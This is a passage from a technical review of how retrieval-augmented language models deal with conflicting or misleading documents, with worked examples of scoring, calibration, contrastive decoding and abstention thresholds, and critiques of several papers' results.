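Han and colleagues also tested whether a second signal could identify the answers that confidence fails to flag. They trained a small logistic model, the detector, to estimate the probability *r* that an answer is confidently wrong, which they defined as wrong with a confidence above 0.7. Its inputs were three measures of the answering model's uncertainty and numerical representations of the meaning of the question and documents. If *c* is the model's confidence, the combined score is:

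$$s = (1 - \alpha)\,c - \alpha\,r$$

In the main experiments, α was 0.5. Suppose the answer to one question has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.60, and the answer to another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. Their scores are 0.175 and 0.35, so the system would answer the second question before the first, even though the first answer has the higher confidence.

Han and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of the questions and chose thresholds meant to answer 75%, 50% or 25% of them. They then applied these thresholds to the remaining questions. The table gives the accuracy of the answers that remained, with the gain over confidence alone in brackets:

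| Target share answered | Incorrect document only | Incorrect document first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47.2% (+7.2 points) | 79.6% (+3.6 points) |
| 50% | 60.8% (+20.4 points) | 88.0% (+10.4 points) |
| 25% | 72.6% (+33.4 points) | 94.1% (+14.4 points) |

With only the incorrect document, selecting answers by confidence did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 40% however few questions the system answered. The detector provided most of the improvement there, and ranking answers by its output alone gained 24.3 points at the 25% target. With both documents, the detector alone gained only 5.4 points at that target, compared with 14.4 for the combined score, so both parts of the combined score were useful.

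The comparison at the 25% target isn't entirely fair, because more questions were answered using confidence alone (38.5% in one condition and 40.2% in the other) than using the combined score (22.1% and 25.0%). Ties in confidence probably account for much of this difference, since a threshold can't separate answers with the same score. But the accuracy gain from the combined score doesn't depend on this mismatch. When given only the incorrect document, Llama 3.1 answered about a quarter of the questions with either score, and its accuracy was 63.6% with the combined score and 30.4% with confidence alone.

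A more serious problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition. In one condition every document is wrong, and in the other the wrong document always comes first. A detector can learn patterns that hold only in its own condition, and in real use the condition is unknown. The name "conflict-aware" also fits the first condition poorly, because a prompt with one document contains no conflict between documents.

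Han and colleagues tried another version that learned to predict a large drop in confidence compared with the correct document alone, instead of learning from confident errors directly. The table compares how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Signal | AUROC, incorrect document only | AUROC, incorrect document first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.478 | 0.655 |
| Detector trained on confident errors | 0.718 | 0.725 |
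| Detector trained on drops in confidence | 0.460 | 0.581 |

The weaker version is called "cross-condition", but it doesn't test whether a detector works in a condition it wasn't trained for. That would require training on one condition and testing on another, and until somebody does this, the gains show only what is possible when the two conditions match. Even then, abstaining has limited benefit. When the models had only the incorrect document, using the combined score to decide when to abstain gave 72.6% accuracy on the roughly one-fifth of questions they answered. With no document, they got 82.4% of all the questions right.

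### When sources differ in credibility

The documents in HealthContradict come without descriptions of their sources, so the models had to judge the text itself. CONFACT, the set of 611 claims on which Ge and colleagues tested source descriptions, includes them. To build it, they took 3,180 claims that earlier datasets had labelled as true or false and had GPT-4 turn them into yes/no questions. They collected ten Google results for each question and kept the claims for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides.

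The correct answer is "no" for 486 of these claims, so a program that always answers "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. Accuracy alone can therefore make a poor method look good. Ge and colleagues also report macro-F1, which measures performance on the "yes" and "no" questions separately and then gives the two equal weight. The table compares an invented program that always answers "no" with results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

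| Method | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 79.5 | 44.3 |
| Majority vote over separate passages | 79.9 | 46.0 |
| Direct answer | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Direct answer with source descriptions | 73.2 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 77.6 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning with source descriptions | 78.1 | 68.3 |

Majority voting gave Llama its highest accuracy, but this was little better than always answering "no". Reasoning before the answer helped about as much as source descriptions, and combining the two added almost nothing. Ge and colleagues describe a 10-point improvement in F1 for Llama 3.1, but their published results on this test set show a gain of at most 3.2 points over answering directly. With GPT-4o-mini, source descriptions raised macro-F1 by less than one point.

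Ge and colleagues then examined 50 of Llama's wrong answers. The model often followed the majority view, even when three low-credibility sources contradicted one authoritative source. In a question about hurricanes and climate change, it followed the page that shared more words with the question. *SealQA* (2025) cites a similar 2024 finding that models rely more on superficial relevance than on signs of credibility such as scientific references.

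### Choosing between documents while writing

Li and colleagues address conflicts between documents by changing how the model picks each token. So that models could not answer from memory, they built a test set called DRQA from 568 invented facts about companies, such as the percentage by which a grocery chain reduced its food waste. Each question comes with one correct document and several misleading or unhelpful ones. Some of these give a false figure in tentative language, some give an outdated figure, with only the document's date to show that it is old, and some contain no answer.

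The method, dual-confidence contrastive decoding (DCCD), first asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, is the document-level confidence $q_i$ of document *i*. As the model writes, DCCD also calculates a token-level confidence $c_{i,t}$ for each document, which is high when the document makes one next token stand out at step *t*. It adds the two together:

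$$s_{i,t} = q_i + c_{i,t}$$

DCCD then finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals. It takes the token scores the model produces with all the documents in the prompt and moves them towards the scores it produces with the best document alone and away from those with the worst:

$$z_t = z_t^{\text{full}} + (s_t^{+} - s_t^{-})(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})$$

*z* stands for the scores of possible next tokens before the model turns them into probabilities, and the plus and minus signs mark the best and worst document. Suppose the best document's total is 1.6 and the worst document's is 0.7, a difference of 0.9. With all the documents, the token "8" scores 2.0 and the token "5" scores 2.4, so the model would write "5". If "8" scores 4.0 with the best document and 1.5 with the worst, its new score is 2.0 + 0.9 × (4.0 − 1.5) = 4.25. If "5" scores 1.0 with the best document and 1.5 with the worst,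 its new score is 2.4 + 0.9 × (1.0 − 1.5) = 1.95, so the model writes "8" instead.

The table gives the share of DRQA questions that three open models answered correctly, according to a language-model judge, with 5 or 10 documents in the prompt:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, 5 | DCCD, 5 | Ordinary prompt, 10 | DCCD, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
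| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

DCCD helped every model, but at least 78% of the answers were still wrong. More documents made the task harder because only one of them was correct. On four standard question sets, where memory can help and the documents conflict less, the gains over an ordinary prompt were at most 1.7 points.

Nearly all the benefit on DRQA came from asking whether each document could answer the question. Without this step, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy with five documents fell by 6.3 points, to below its accuracy with an ordinary prompt. Leaving out token-level confidence changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points. A false document can make the next token very predictable, so token-level confidence is a poor guide to which document is right.

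The question about each document has a similar weakness. A false or outdated document can contain everything needed to answer, so high document-level confidence doesn't mean the answer is true. This confidence is mainly useful for excluding documents that don't address the question. DCCD also evaluates each document separately when it chooses the best and worst ones, but recognising an outdated figure requires comparing dates. It also takes a lot of computation, because at each token the model has to process the answer so far once with each document and once with all of them together.

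### Following the passages, following memory or reporting both

Passages should take priority when a model has no way to know the answer. On DRQA, for example, all three models scored zero without documents. When a model does have useful knowledge, following a passage is worthwhile only if the passage is likely enough to be right. Suppose that each HealthContradict question came with one document, which was correct with probability *p*. From the average accuracies, using the document would beat memory when:

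$$0.916\,p + 0.425\,(1 - p) > 0.824$$

This holds when *p* is above 0.81. The break-even point for individual models ranges from 0.73 to 0.87, so documents that are right three times out of four would have made most of these models less accurate. The break-even point should be lower for questions where a model's memory is weaker.

NOVA's rule of answering from memory when passages conflict would have helped on HealthContradict. The models there averaged 82% accuracy from memory, compared with 77% when the prompt included both conflicting documents, averaged over the two document orders. On DRQA, the same rule would have produced only wrong answers.

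Another option is to report the disagreement to the user. Cattan and colleagues recommend this for disputed opinions and research, where a single confident answer would be misleading. It also lets users apply knowledge that the model lacks. A model can report a disagreement and still answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) prompts the model not to abstain solely because the documents disagree, if they still allow an answer that takes the conflict into account.

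Users may not be able to resolve the conflict either. Ge and colleagues had four language-technology researchers each judge ten CONFACT claims. Their accuracy was 49.5% without source information and 50.3% with expert ratings. They often answered "unsure", which probably lowered these figures, and the test was too small to show whether ratings help. Still, it suggests that conflicting pages can leave even educated readers undecided.

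Reporting both sides can give a false statement more credit than it deserves. If one careless guidebook says the opera house opened in 1965 and every primary source says 1973, presenting the year as disputed would mislead the user. The model should answer 1973 and mention the guidebook only if the user is likely to see it. If two credible sources disagree and the model has no good reason to prefer one, it should give both dates with their sources and lower its confidence in each.

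## Combining retrieval compatibility with model likelihood

A system can combine how well the retrieved passages support an answer with the probability the model assigns to it, since neither following the passages nor answering from memory works best for every question. It can do this while the model generates the answer, by mixing two sets of probabilities, or afterwards, by turning both signals into one estimate of whether the answer is right.

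### Mixing probabilities while the model writes

The original RAG system of Lewis and colleagues averages the answer's probability over the retrieved passages, using the retriever's probabilities as weights. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened, and the retriever returns three passages. Two give the year 1973. The other describes the roof tiles, so with that passage the generator falls back on a wrong date from its training:

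| Passage | Retriever's weight | Probability of "1973" | Probability of "1965" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gives 1973 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| B, gives 1973 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C, describes the tiles | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The weights reflect how well each passage matches the question, which is only weak evidence that the passage is true. If passage A gave 1965 instead, with the same weight and the two probabilities swapped, the sum for "1965" would rise to about 0.6 and the system would give the wrong year.

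Another approach keeps the model's prediction separate from the retrieved evidence and mixes the two. Biau and Boyer cite the k-nearest-neighbour language models that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, which use a fixed mixing weight. In Biau and Boyer's simplified version, the system finds the *k* stored examples closest to a question *x*, such as questions it has answered before. If $r(y \mid x)$ is the share of those examples with the answer *y*, the mixture is:

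$$p(y \mid x) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\, r(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "1965" a probability of 0.7 and "1973" a probability of 0.1, while eight of the ten nearest examples have the answer 1973 and two have 1965. With λ at 0.25, "1965" leads by 0.58 to 0.28, but with λ at 0.6, "1973" leads by 0.52 to 0.40. A fixed λ will give the retrieved examples too much weight when they are off topic and too little when they are good.

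### A score for disagreement

To vary λ from question to question, Biau and Boyer calculate a trust weight *w* from the distances $d_j$ between the question and the retrieved examples:

$$w = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j^2}$$

The weight is close to 1 when the examples are very similar to the question and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. Biau and Boyer also use it in a discordance score, which is meant to indicate the risk of a hallucination. If $y_r$ is the most common answer among the retrieved examples, the score is:

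$$H = w \left(1 - p_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)\right)$$

In the example, $y_r$ is 1973 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The discordance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with a trust weight of 0.9, but only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with a trust weight of 0.2, because the retrieved examples may be about something else.

A low score doesn't mean that the answer has support. The discordance would also be 0.18 if the trust weight were 0.9 and the model gave 1973 a probability of 0.8. The evidence would then be relevant and the model would mostly agree with it, whereas here the system has found almost no relevant evidence.

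A high score can also count against a right answer. Biau and Boyer show that when some of the stored answers in a collection are wrong, the trust weight doesn't change, because it depends only on distance. If the model correctly gave 1973 a probability of 0.9 but most of the nearest examples had the answer 1965, the score would again be high.

Biau and Boyer also derive the best possible choice between the two predictions. If $\ell_{\text{LM}}$ and $\ell_r$ are the expected losses from using the model alone and the retrieved examples alone, the system should use the examples when:

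$$\ell_r + \zeta(1 - w) < \ell_{\text{LM}}$$

The constant ζ sets the penalty for relying on distant examples. Both losses depend on the true probabilities of the answers, which a working system would need to estimate.

The experiments use artificial data and images of handwritten digits, and don't involve a language model. Biau and Boyer trained a simple classifier on digits after replacing 30% of the labels with random ones, then combined it with a search over correctly labelled images. The combination got 95.4% of the 540 test images right, compared with 94.4% for the search alone and 93.3% for the classifier alone. The gain over the search alone is about five images.

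### Treating faithful and unfaithful claims differently

Fadeeva and colleagues combine the two signals after the model has written its answer. Their method, FRANQ, starts from the fact that a claim is either faithful to the retrieved passages or not. If *T* means that the claim is true and *F* that it is faithful, the probability that it is true has two parts:

$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F)$$

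Writing each part as a product gives the formula that FRANQ uses:

$$P(T) = P(F)\,P(T \mid F) + \left(1 - P(F)\right) P(T \mid \text{not } F)$$

The formula is exact, but a system has to estimate each of its three probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues choose different estimators for long answers, which they split into claims, and short answers, which they treat as one claim:

| Probability | Long answers | Short answers |
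|---|---|---|
| That the claim is faithful | AlignScore for the claim | AlignScore for the question and answer together |
| That it is true if faithful | Likelihood of its tokens with the passages | Semantic entropy |
| That it is true if unfaithful | Likelihood of its tokens without the passages | EigV |

AlignScore is much better at judging faithfulness than truth. On claims from long answers by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC for faithfulness was 0.86. It also gives many intermediate scores. For example, one passage states that most chestnuts ripen within 10 to 30 days, and the model claimed that this period is the best time to harvest them. The score was 0.61, since the passage comes close to the claim without quite supporting it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 made FRANQ less accurate.

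A faithful claim can still be wrong if the passage is wrong, or if the model picks the wrong name from an accurate passage. For long answers, FRANQ estimates this risk from the claim's likelihood with the passages in the prompt. An unfaithful claim probably comes from the model's parametric knowledge, so FRANQ removes the passages before calculating the likelihood. For unfaithful claims, the AUROC for predicting truth was 0.67 without the passages and 0.54 with them.

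For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy and EigV, which both measure how much repeated answers vary. The model writes those answers with the passages in the prompt, so even the estimate for unfaithful answers depends on the retrieved text.

### Turning scores into probabilities

None of these scores for truth can go straight into the formula. A true claim of twenty tokens may have a likelihood of 0.05, and EigV is roughly a count of meanings. Fadeeva and colleagues convert them using isotonic regression, which takes claims with known outcomes and fits a function that never decreases as the score rises. Among such functions, it chooses the one with the smallest squared error:

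$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f(u_i) - t_i\right)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of claim *i*, with higher scores indicating more confidence, and $t_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Six invented claims show the result:

| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | False | False | True | False | True | True |
| Converted score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

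The claims with scores of 0.20 and 0.35 are in the wrong order, so the method gives them their average outcome, 0.5. With hundreds of claims, the steps become smaller and fewer of them end at exactly 0 or 1.

The main version of FRANQ fits one function to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones. This matches the formula, which uses the probability that a claim is true in each case. About 120 graded examples were enough for short answers and 300 for long ones.

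On long answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, conversion reduced FRANQ's ECE from 0.44 to 0.03. But about 94% of the claims were true, so assigning every claim a confidence of 0.94 would also give an ECE near zero.

### An example, and a missing distinction

The table applies the formula to three claims about the opera house. The faithfulness scores are the highest entailment scores from the earlier example, and the other inputs are invented:

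| Claim | Faithful | True if faithful | True if unfaithful | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed the building. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Construction began in 1959. | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| The building opened in 1965. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For the 1959 claim, the calculation is 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.86. No passage mentions when construction began, but the model's memory supports the date, so the claim keeps a high score.

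The false 1965 claim gets almost the same score, even though a passage gives the year as 1973. FRANQ treats claims that the passages contradict like claims they don't mention, relying on the model's memory for both. Fadeeva and colleagues merged the two groups in their labels because contradicted claims made up less than 5% of their data. Contradictions are probably more common when a system searches for new passages after the model has answered.

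Splitting unfaithful claims into contradicted and unmentioned ones would fix this. If *E*, *C* and *N* mean that the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then:

$$P(T) = P(E)P(T \mid E) + P(C)P(T \mid C) + P(N)P(T \mid N)$$

The checker in the earlier example gave the 1965 claim a contradiction score of 0.96. If 16% of contradicted claims are true, the claim's estimated probability of being true drops from 0.85 to 0.19. The 1959 claim, with a contradiction score of 0.12, falls only to 0.77. A developer would need enough contradicted claims already known to be true or false to estimate that 16%.

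### How much FRANQ improves on a single signal

Fadeeva and colleagues measure how well a score identifies answers to discard with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The table gives averages over four sets of short questions, with 1,000 test questions in each:

| Model | AlignScore alone | Semantic entropy alone | Best single signal | FRANQ |
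|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.224 | 0.519 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Falcon, 3B | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Gemma, 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

FRANQ is far better than comparing the answer with the passages alone, but only slightly better than the best single signal. For the smaller Llama model, the gain over semantic entropy is 0.016, and each figure has a published uncertainty of 0.008. FRANQ also scored lower than a single signal on two of the four question sets. It scored 0.409 on Natural Questions, where a measure of similarity between sampled answers scored 0.421, and 0.477 on PopQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.496.

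FRANQ's more useful advantage may be consistency. Semantic entropy is the best single signal for two models but does badly on Falcon, and a developer may not know in advance which signal suits a new model. FRANQ used the same estimators for all four models. However, EigV alone came within about 0.05 of FRANQ on each model, and it needs neither a checker nor graded answers.

Combining signals without converting them first can work worse than using one signal alone. On the smaller Llama model, FRANQ with raw scores had a PRR of 0.403, well below that of semantic entropy. Fadeeva and colleagues chose FRANQ's estimators by comparing combinations on questions from the same datasets they used for testing, which may slightly favour FRANQ.

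The results for long answers are less stable. They come from 76 questions, and few of the claims are false. The table compares the best general uncertainty measure with three versions of FRANQ, using PRR again:

| Model | Best general measure | Raw scores | One conversion for all claims | Separate conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.207 | 0.181 | 0.256 | 0.223 |
| Falcon, 3B | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.090 | 0.354 |
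| Llama, 8B | 0.138 | 0.162 | −0.047 | 0.184 |
| Gemma, 4B | 0.216 | 0.200 | 0.401 | 0.208 |

For each model, at least one version of FRANQ beat the general measures, but the best version varied by model. The version with a single conversion for all claims had the highest PRR for Gemma but did worse than random for the larger Llama. That Llama test had about 25 false claims among 500, so a few of them could change the result a lot. The version with separate conversions is the fairest to judge because Fadeeva and colleagues present it as their main method, and it beat the general measures for three of the four models.

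The prompt for long answers also suits FRANQ. It instructed the models to take half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, and about 60% of the claims were unfaithful. Most RAG systems instruct the model to stay with the passages, so the likelihood computed without the passages helps with fewer claims.

The extra cost is moderate. On short questions, the smaller Llama model took 2.2 seconds to answer and FRANQ added 1.7 seconds.

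### When the passages are false

In the hardest test for FRANQ, GPT-4o added errors to half of the passages, and agreement with the passages was useless on its own. Semantic entropy still reached a PRR of 0.447, and FRANQ reached 0.478. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that FRANQ is robust to misleading evidence.

The usual estimators give FRANQ little protection against a false passage. Suppose a passage wrongly calls Utzon Norwegian and the model repeats this in every answer. AlignScore might be 0.94 and semantic entropy very low, so the estimated chance that the claim is true if faithful might be 0.90. If the chance estimated from the model's memory is 0.30, FRANQ's overall estimate is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.86.

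Fadeeva and colleagues report that a different estimator, the likelihood without the passages, works best for faithful claims in this test. With that change, the estimate for the claim about Utzon drops to 0.30. They don't explicitly state whether the 0.478 figure comes from the changed version, but their discussion suggests that it does.

If so, the result depends on the developer knowing that the passages are unreliable. The change would probably reduce accuracy when the passages are good. Among answers that AlignScore rated as mostly faithful, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.510, compared with 0.295 for the likelihood without passages. The detectors of Han and colleagues have a similar weakness, because each was trained on a single known condition.

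A fairer test would choose the estimators and the conversion in advance, then apply them to a mix of accurate and altered passages. A system could also use an estimate of how reliable the source is to decide how much weight to give memory when a claim is faithful.

### Feeding every signal into one model

FRANQ fixes in advance how its signals interact. Another option is to measure as many signals as possible and let a small model learn how much each one matters. Oehri and colleagues describe this approach in a framework called UniCR, which uses four groups of inputs:

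- the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens and the model's average uncertainty at each token
- the agreement between several sampled answers
- the claim support rate, mean maximum entailment and conflict score
- results from tools, such as whether a computer program passes its tests

The default choice for the small model is logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. With likelihood *L*, sample agreement *A*, claim support rate *S* and conflict *K*, an invented version might be:

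$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \qquad z = -4 + 3L + 2A + 2S - 2.5K$$

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, each with the same likelihood per token and the same agreement between samples:

| Answer | *L* | *A* | *S* | *K* | *z* | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
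| Contradicted by a passage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | −2.10 | 0.11 |

Likelihood alone would rate the three answers equally. The model weights support and conflict separately, so it can also distinguish an answer the passages contradict from one they don't mention, which FRANQ can't do.

Here *z* is the log odds that the answer is right, so the weights act much like the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. Raising the conflict score from 0.05 to 0.96 divides the odds by about 10. Fitting all the weights together also reduces double counting. If likelihood and sample agreement usually rise together, each can get a smaller weight than it would have alone.

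A drawback of the additive formula is that a contradiction always divides the odds by the same amount, whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a carelessly written blog. Likelihood also has the same effect whether or not the passages support the answer. A developer can add source reliability as an input, or products of two inputs, but each addition requires more graded answers.

To fit the weights, UniCR minimises a standard loss for predicted probabilities plus a penalty for poor calibration. The training target is simple for short answers, which either match a reference answer or don't. For an answer with *n* claims, UniCR instead calculates a target from the retrieved passages, where $e_i$ is the probability that they entail claim *i*:

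$$\tilde{r} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{claim } i \text{ is not contradicted}]$$

This makes the training circular, because the small model learns to predict how well the passages support an answer, which is already one of its inputs. If a passage calls Utzon a Norwegian and no other passage contradicts it, the false claim receives a high target. A developer who wants the probability that a long answer is true needs labels from people or from sources outside the retrieved passages.

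UniCR compares the final probability with a threshold to decide whether to answer. The preprint's claims of improvement on several tasks are not usable as evidence, because it lacks the result tables that its text mentions, doesn't name the language models it tested, and lists placeholder email addresses for eight of its nine authors.

Fadeeva and colleagues provide better evidence on whether this kind of combination works. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on all their signals. On short answers, XGBoost had a lower PRR than the best single signal for three of the four models. For the smaller Llama, XGBoost scored 0.494 and the best single signal scored 0.525. For the fourth model, Gemma, XGBoost scored 0.301, higher than any single signal or FRANQ.

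One likely reason for the mixed results is that each question set had only 200 training questions, too few for a flexible method with many inputs. Logistic regression has fewer parameters to fit and might do better, but the comparison didn't include it. The first tree XGBoost learned for long answers from the smaller Llama closely resembled FRANQ. It split first on AlignScore, then on the likelihood with the passages if the score was high and without them if it was low.

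### Separating conflict from ignorance

A single probability can hide why a system is uncertain. An estimate of 0.5 may mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence at all. One way to keep these cases apart is to record how much evidence supports each of *K* possibilities. If $e_k$ is the amount of evidence for possibility *k*, the belief in it and the remaining ignorance *u* are:

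$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S} \qquad u = \frac{K}{S} \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

The beliefs and the ignorance add to 1. For a yes/no question, nine units of evidence on each side give *S* = 20, a belief of 0.45 in each answer, and an ignorance of 0.10. With no evidence, both beliefs are 0 and the ignorance is 1. A single probability for either answer would be 0.5 in both cases.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, apply this idea to RAG with two small networks attached to a language model. One estimates the amounts of evidence when the model has the retrieved passages, and the other does so when it has only the question. Each estimate leads to a belief that the answer has support, a belief that it doesn't, and an ignorance. Conflict is the product of opposing beliefs, added up over the two ways in which they can disagree:

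$$\kappa = b_{\text{yes}}^{\text{memory}}\, b_{\text{no}}^{\text{passages}} + b_{\text{no}}^{\text{memory}}\, b_{\text{yes}}^{\text{passages}}$$

Two invented cases show why ignorance matters:

| Case | Memory: yes, no, ignorance | Passages: yes, no, ignorance | Conflict κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory has no clear view | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Memory disagrees | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65 |

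Dempster's rule, the classic method for combining the two sources, drops the conflicting part and rescales the rest. In the second case, this leaves a belief of about 0.49 on each side and 0.03 for ignorance. Another method moves the conflicting part to ignorance, which gives 0.17 on each side and 0.66 for ignorance. This avoids suggesting that the evidence has settled much, but it makes a disagreement look like missing evidence. A system that needs to tell users whether the sources disagree or evidence is missing should therefore keep κ as a separate number.

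The conflict score κ in ERA is high when its two networks disagree about whether the passages contain the answer, which the memory network has to guess from the question alone. It doesn't directly measure whether memory and the passages give different answers. Shin and colleagues sort training questions into four categories, according to whether the model can answer from memory and whether the passages contain the answer. They then count an answer as supported if the passages contain it, whatever the model knows. Suppose the model remembers 1965 and a passage correctly gives 1973. Because the passages contain the answer, training teaches both networks to predict "supported", so the conflict should be low even though the dates differ.

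ERA uses the score during training, where it gives more weight to questions with high conflict and low ignorance about the passages. If *γ* controls the strength of the effect and $u^{\text{passages}}$ is the ignorance when the model has the passages, the weight is:

$$1 + \gamma\, \kappa \left(1 - u^{\text{passages}}\right)$$

If *γ* is 1, the second case in the table would count about 1.6 times as much as a question with no conflict. The model learns to answer when its memory or the passages contain the answer, and to reply that it doesn't know otherwise.

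Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that trains on the same four categories without a conflict score, on three sets of factual questions. They used an F1 score that balances answering and abstaining. ERA raised it from 0.465 to 0.545 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.524 to 0.604 for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Removing the memory network made the models worse at deciding when to abstain, and replacing the conflict calculation with a single learned weight gave the lowest overall score among the altered versions.

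Llama and Qwen3 improved in different ways. The Llama model trained with ERA abstained on 76% of the questions that neither memory nor the passages could answer, compared with 60% under the earlier method. Qwen3 abstained on only 41% of such questions, down from 48%, so its higher score came from answering more questions correctly.

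## Using the signal to answer, search again, abstain or train

An estimate that an answer is 70% likely to be right is useful only if it affects what happens next. The system can give the answer, search for more evidence or abstain. Developers can also use retrieved evidence to train a model to make fewer false statements.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs λ, a number between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should answer when that is less than the cost of abstaining:

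$$1 - p < \lambda \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > 1 - \lambda$$

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, λ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. In the earlier example of a combined score, the estimates were 0.90 for an answer the passages support, 0.54 for one they don't mention and 0.11 for one they contradict. The system would give only the first answer. If λ were 0.5, it would give the second as well.

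A lower threshold raises coverage, but it usually raises selective risk too. Imagine 1,000 questions with calibrated estimates: 300 answers at 0.95, 300 at 0.85, 200 at 0.65 and 200 at 0.30. The table shows the result of answering down to each level when λ is 0.2:

| Lowest estimate answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 15 | 5% | 155 |
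| 0.85 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 140 |
| 0.65 | 80% | 130 | 16% | 170 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 270 | 27% | 270 |

The total cost is lowest when the system answers only at 0.85 or above, as the rule predicts. The threshold of 0.8 limits the risk of each answer to 20%, but selective risk is only 10% because all the released answers are above the threshold. A developer who wants a selective risk of at most 20% could therefore lower the threshold to 0.65.

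The rule fails if the probabilities are badly calibrated. If a model is right only half the time when it states 90% confidence, a threshold of 80% will release those answers even though half of them are wrong. To avoid relying on the stated numbers, developers can choose the threshold using answers they have already graded as right or wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose such a threshold with a guarantee attached. The developer defines a loss for each graded question that never rises as the threshold τ gets stricter. For abstention, the loss $L_i(\tau)$ can be 1 if the system answers question *i* wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With *n* graded questions and a tolerance α, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which:

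$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau)}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

The extra 1 covers the possibility that the system answers the next question wrongly. With 99 graded questions and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, because (1 + 9)/100 is 10%. The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most 10%, averaged over possible sets of graded questions.

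This guarantee assumes that the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this assumption, but it usually fails if the graded questions are from last year and the new one is from this year.

UniCR, the framework that feeds likelihood and retrieval scores into one model, includes a step based on this method. Oehri and colleagues define the same loss but then take a quantile of 1 − *c* among the wrong answers, where *c* is the confidence, and describe the two approaches as equivalent. Their printed rule is:

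$$\tau = 1 - \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\left(\{1 - c_i : \text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}\right)$$

This uses the wrong end of the distribution. Suppose ten wrong answers have confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the tolerance is 10%. The 90% quantile of 1 − *c* is 0.85, the ninth of the ten values, so the threshold is 0.15. The system would release the nine wrong answers at or above it. Using the 10% quantile, 0.05, raises the threshold to 0.95, and the system would release only one.

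Even with this correction, the rule limits the share of wrong answers that the system releases. Oehri and colleagues want to limit selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose a threshold releases 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table applies it to two invented sets of 1,000 questions:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers before filtering | 900 and 100 | 200 and 800 |
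| Right and wrong answers released | 720 and 10 | 160 and 80 |
| Share of wrong answers released | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 1% | 8% |
| Selective risk | 1.4% | 33% |

The corrected rule treats the two sets as equally safe. Standard conformal risk control with a tolerance of 10% would also accept both, since it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. But on the hard questions, one in three of the answers users see is wrong.

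### When questions or sources change

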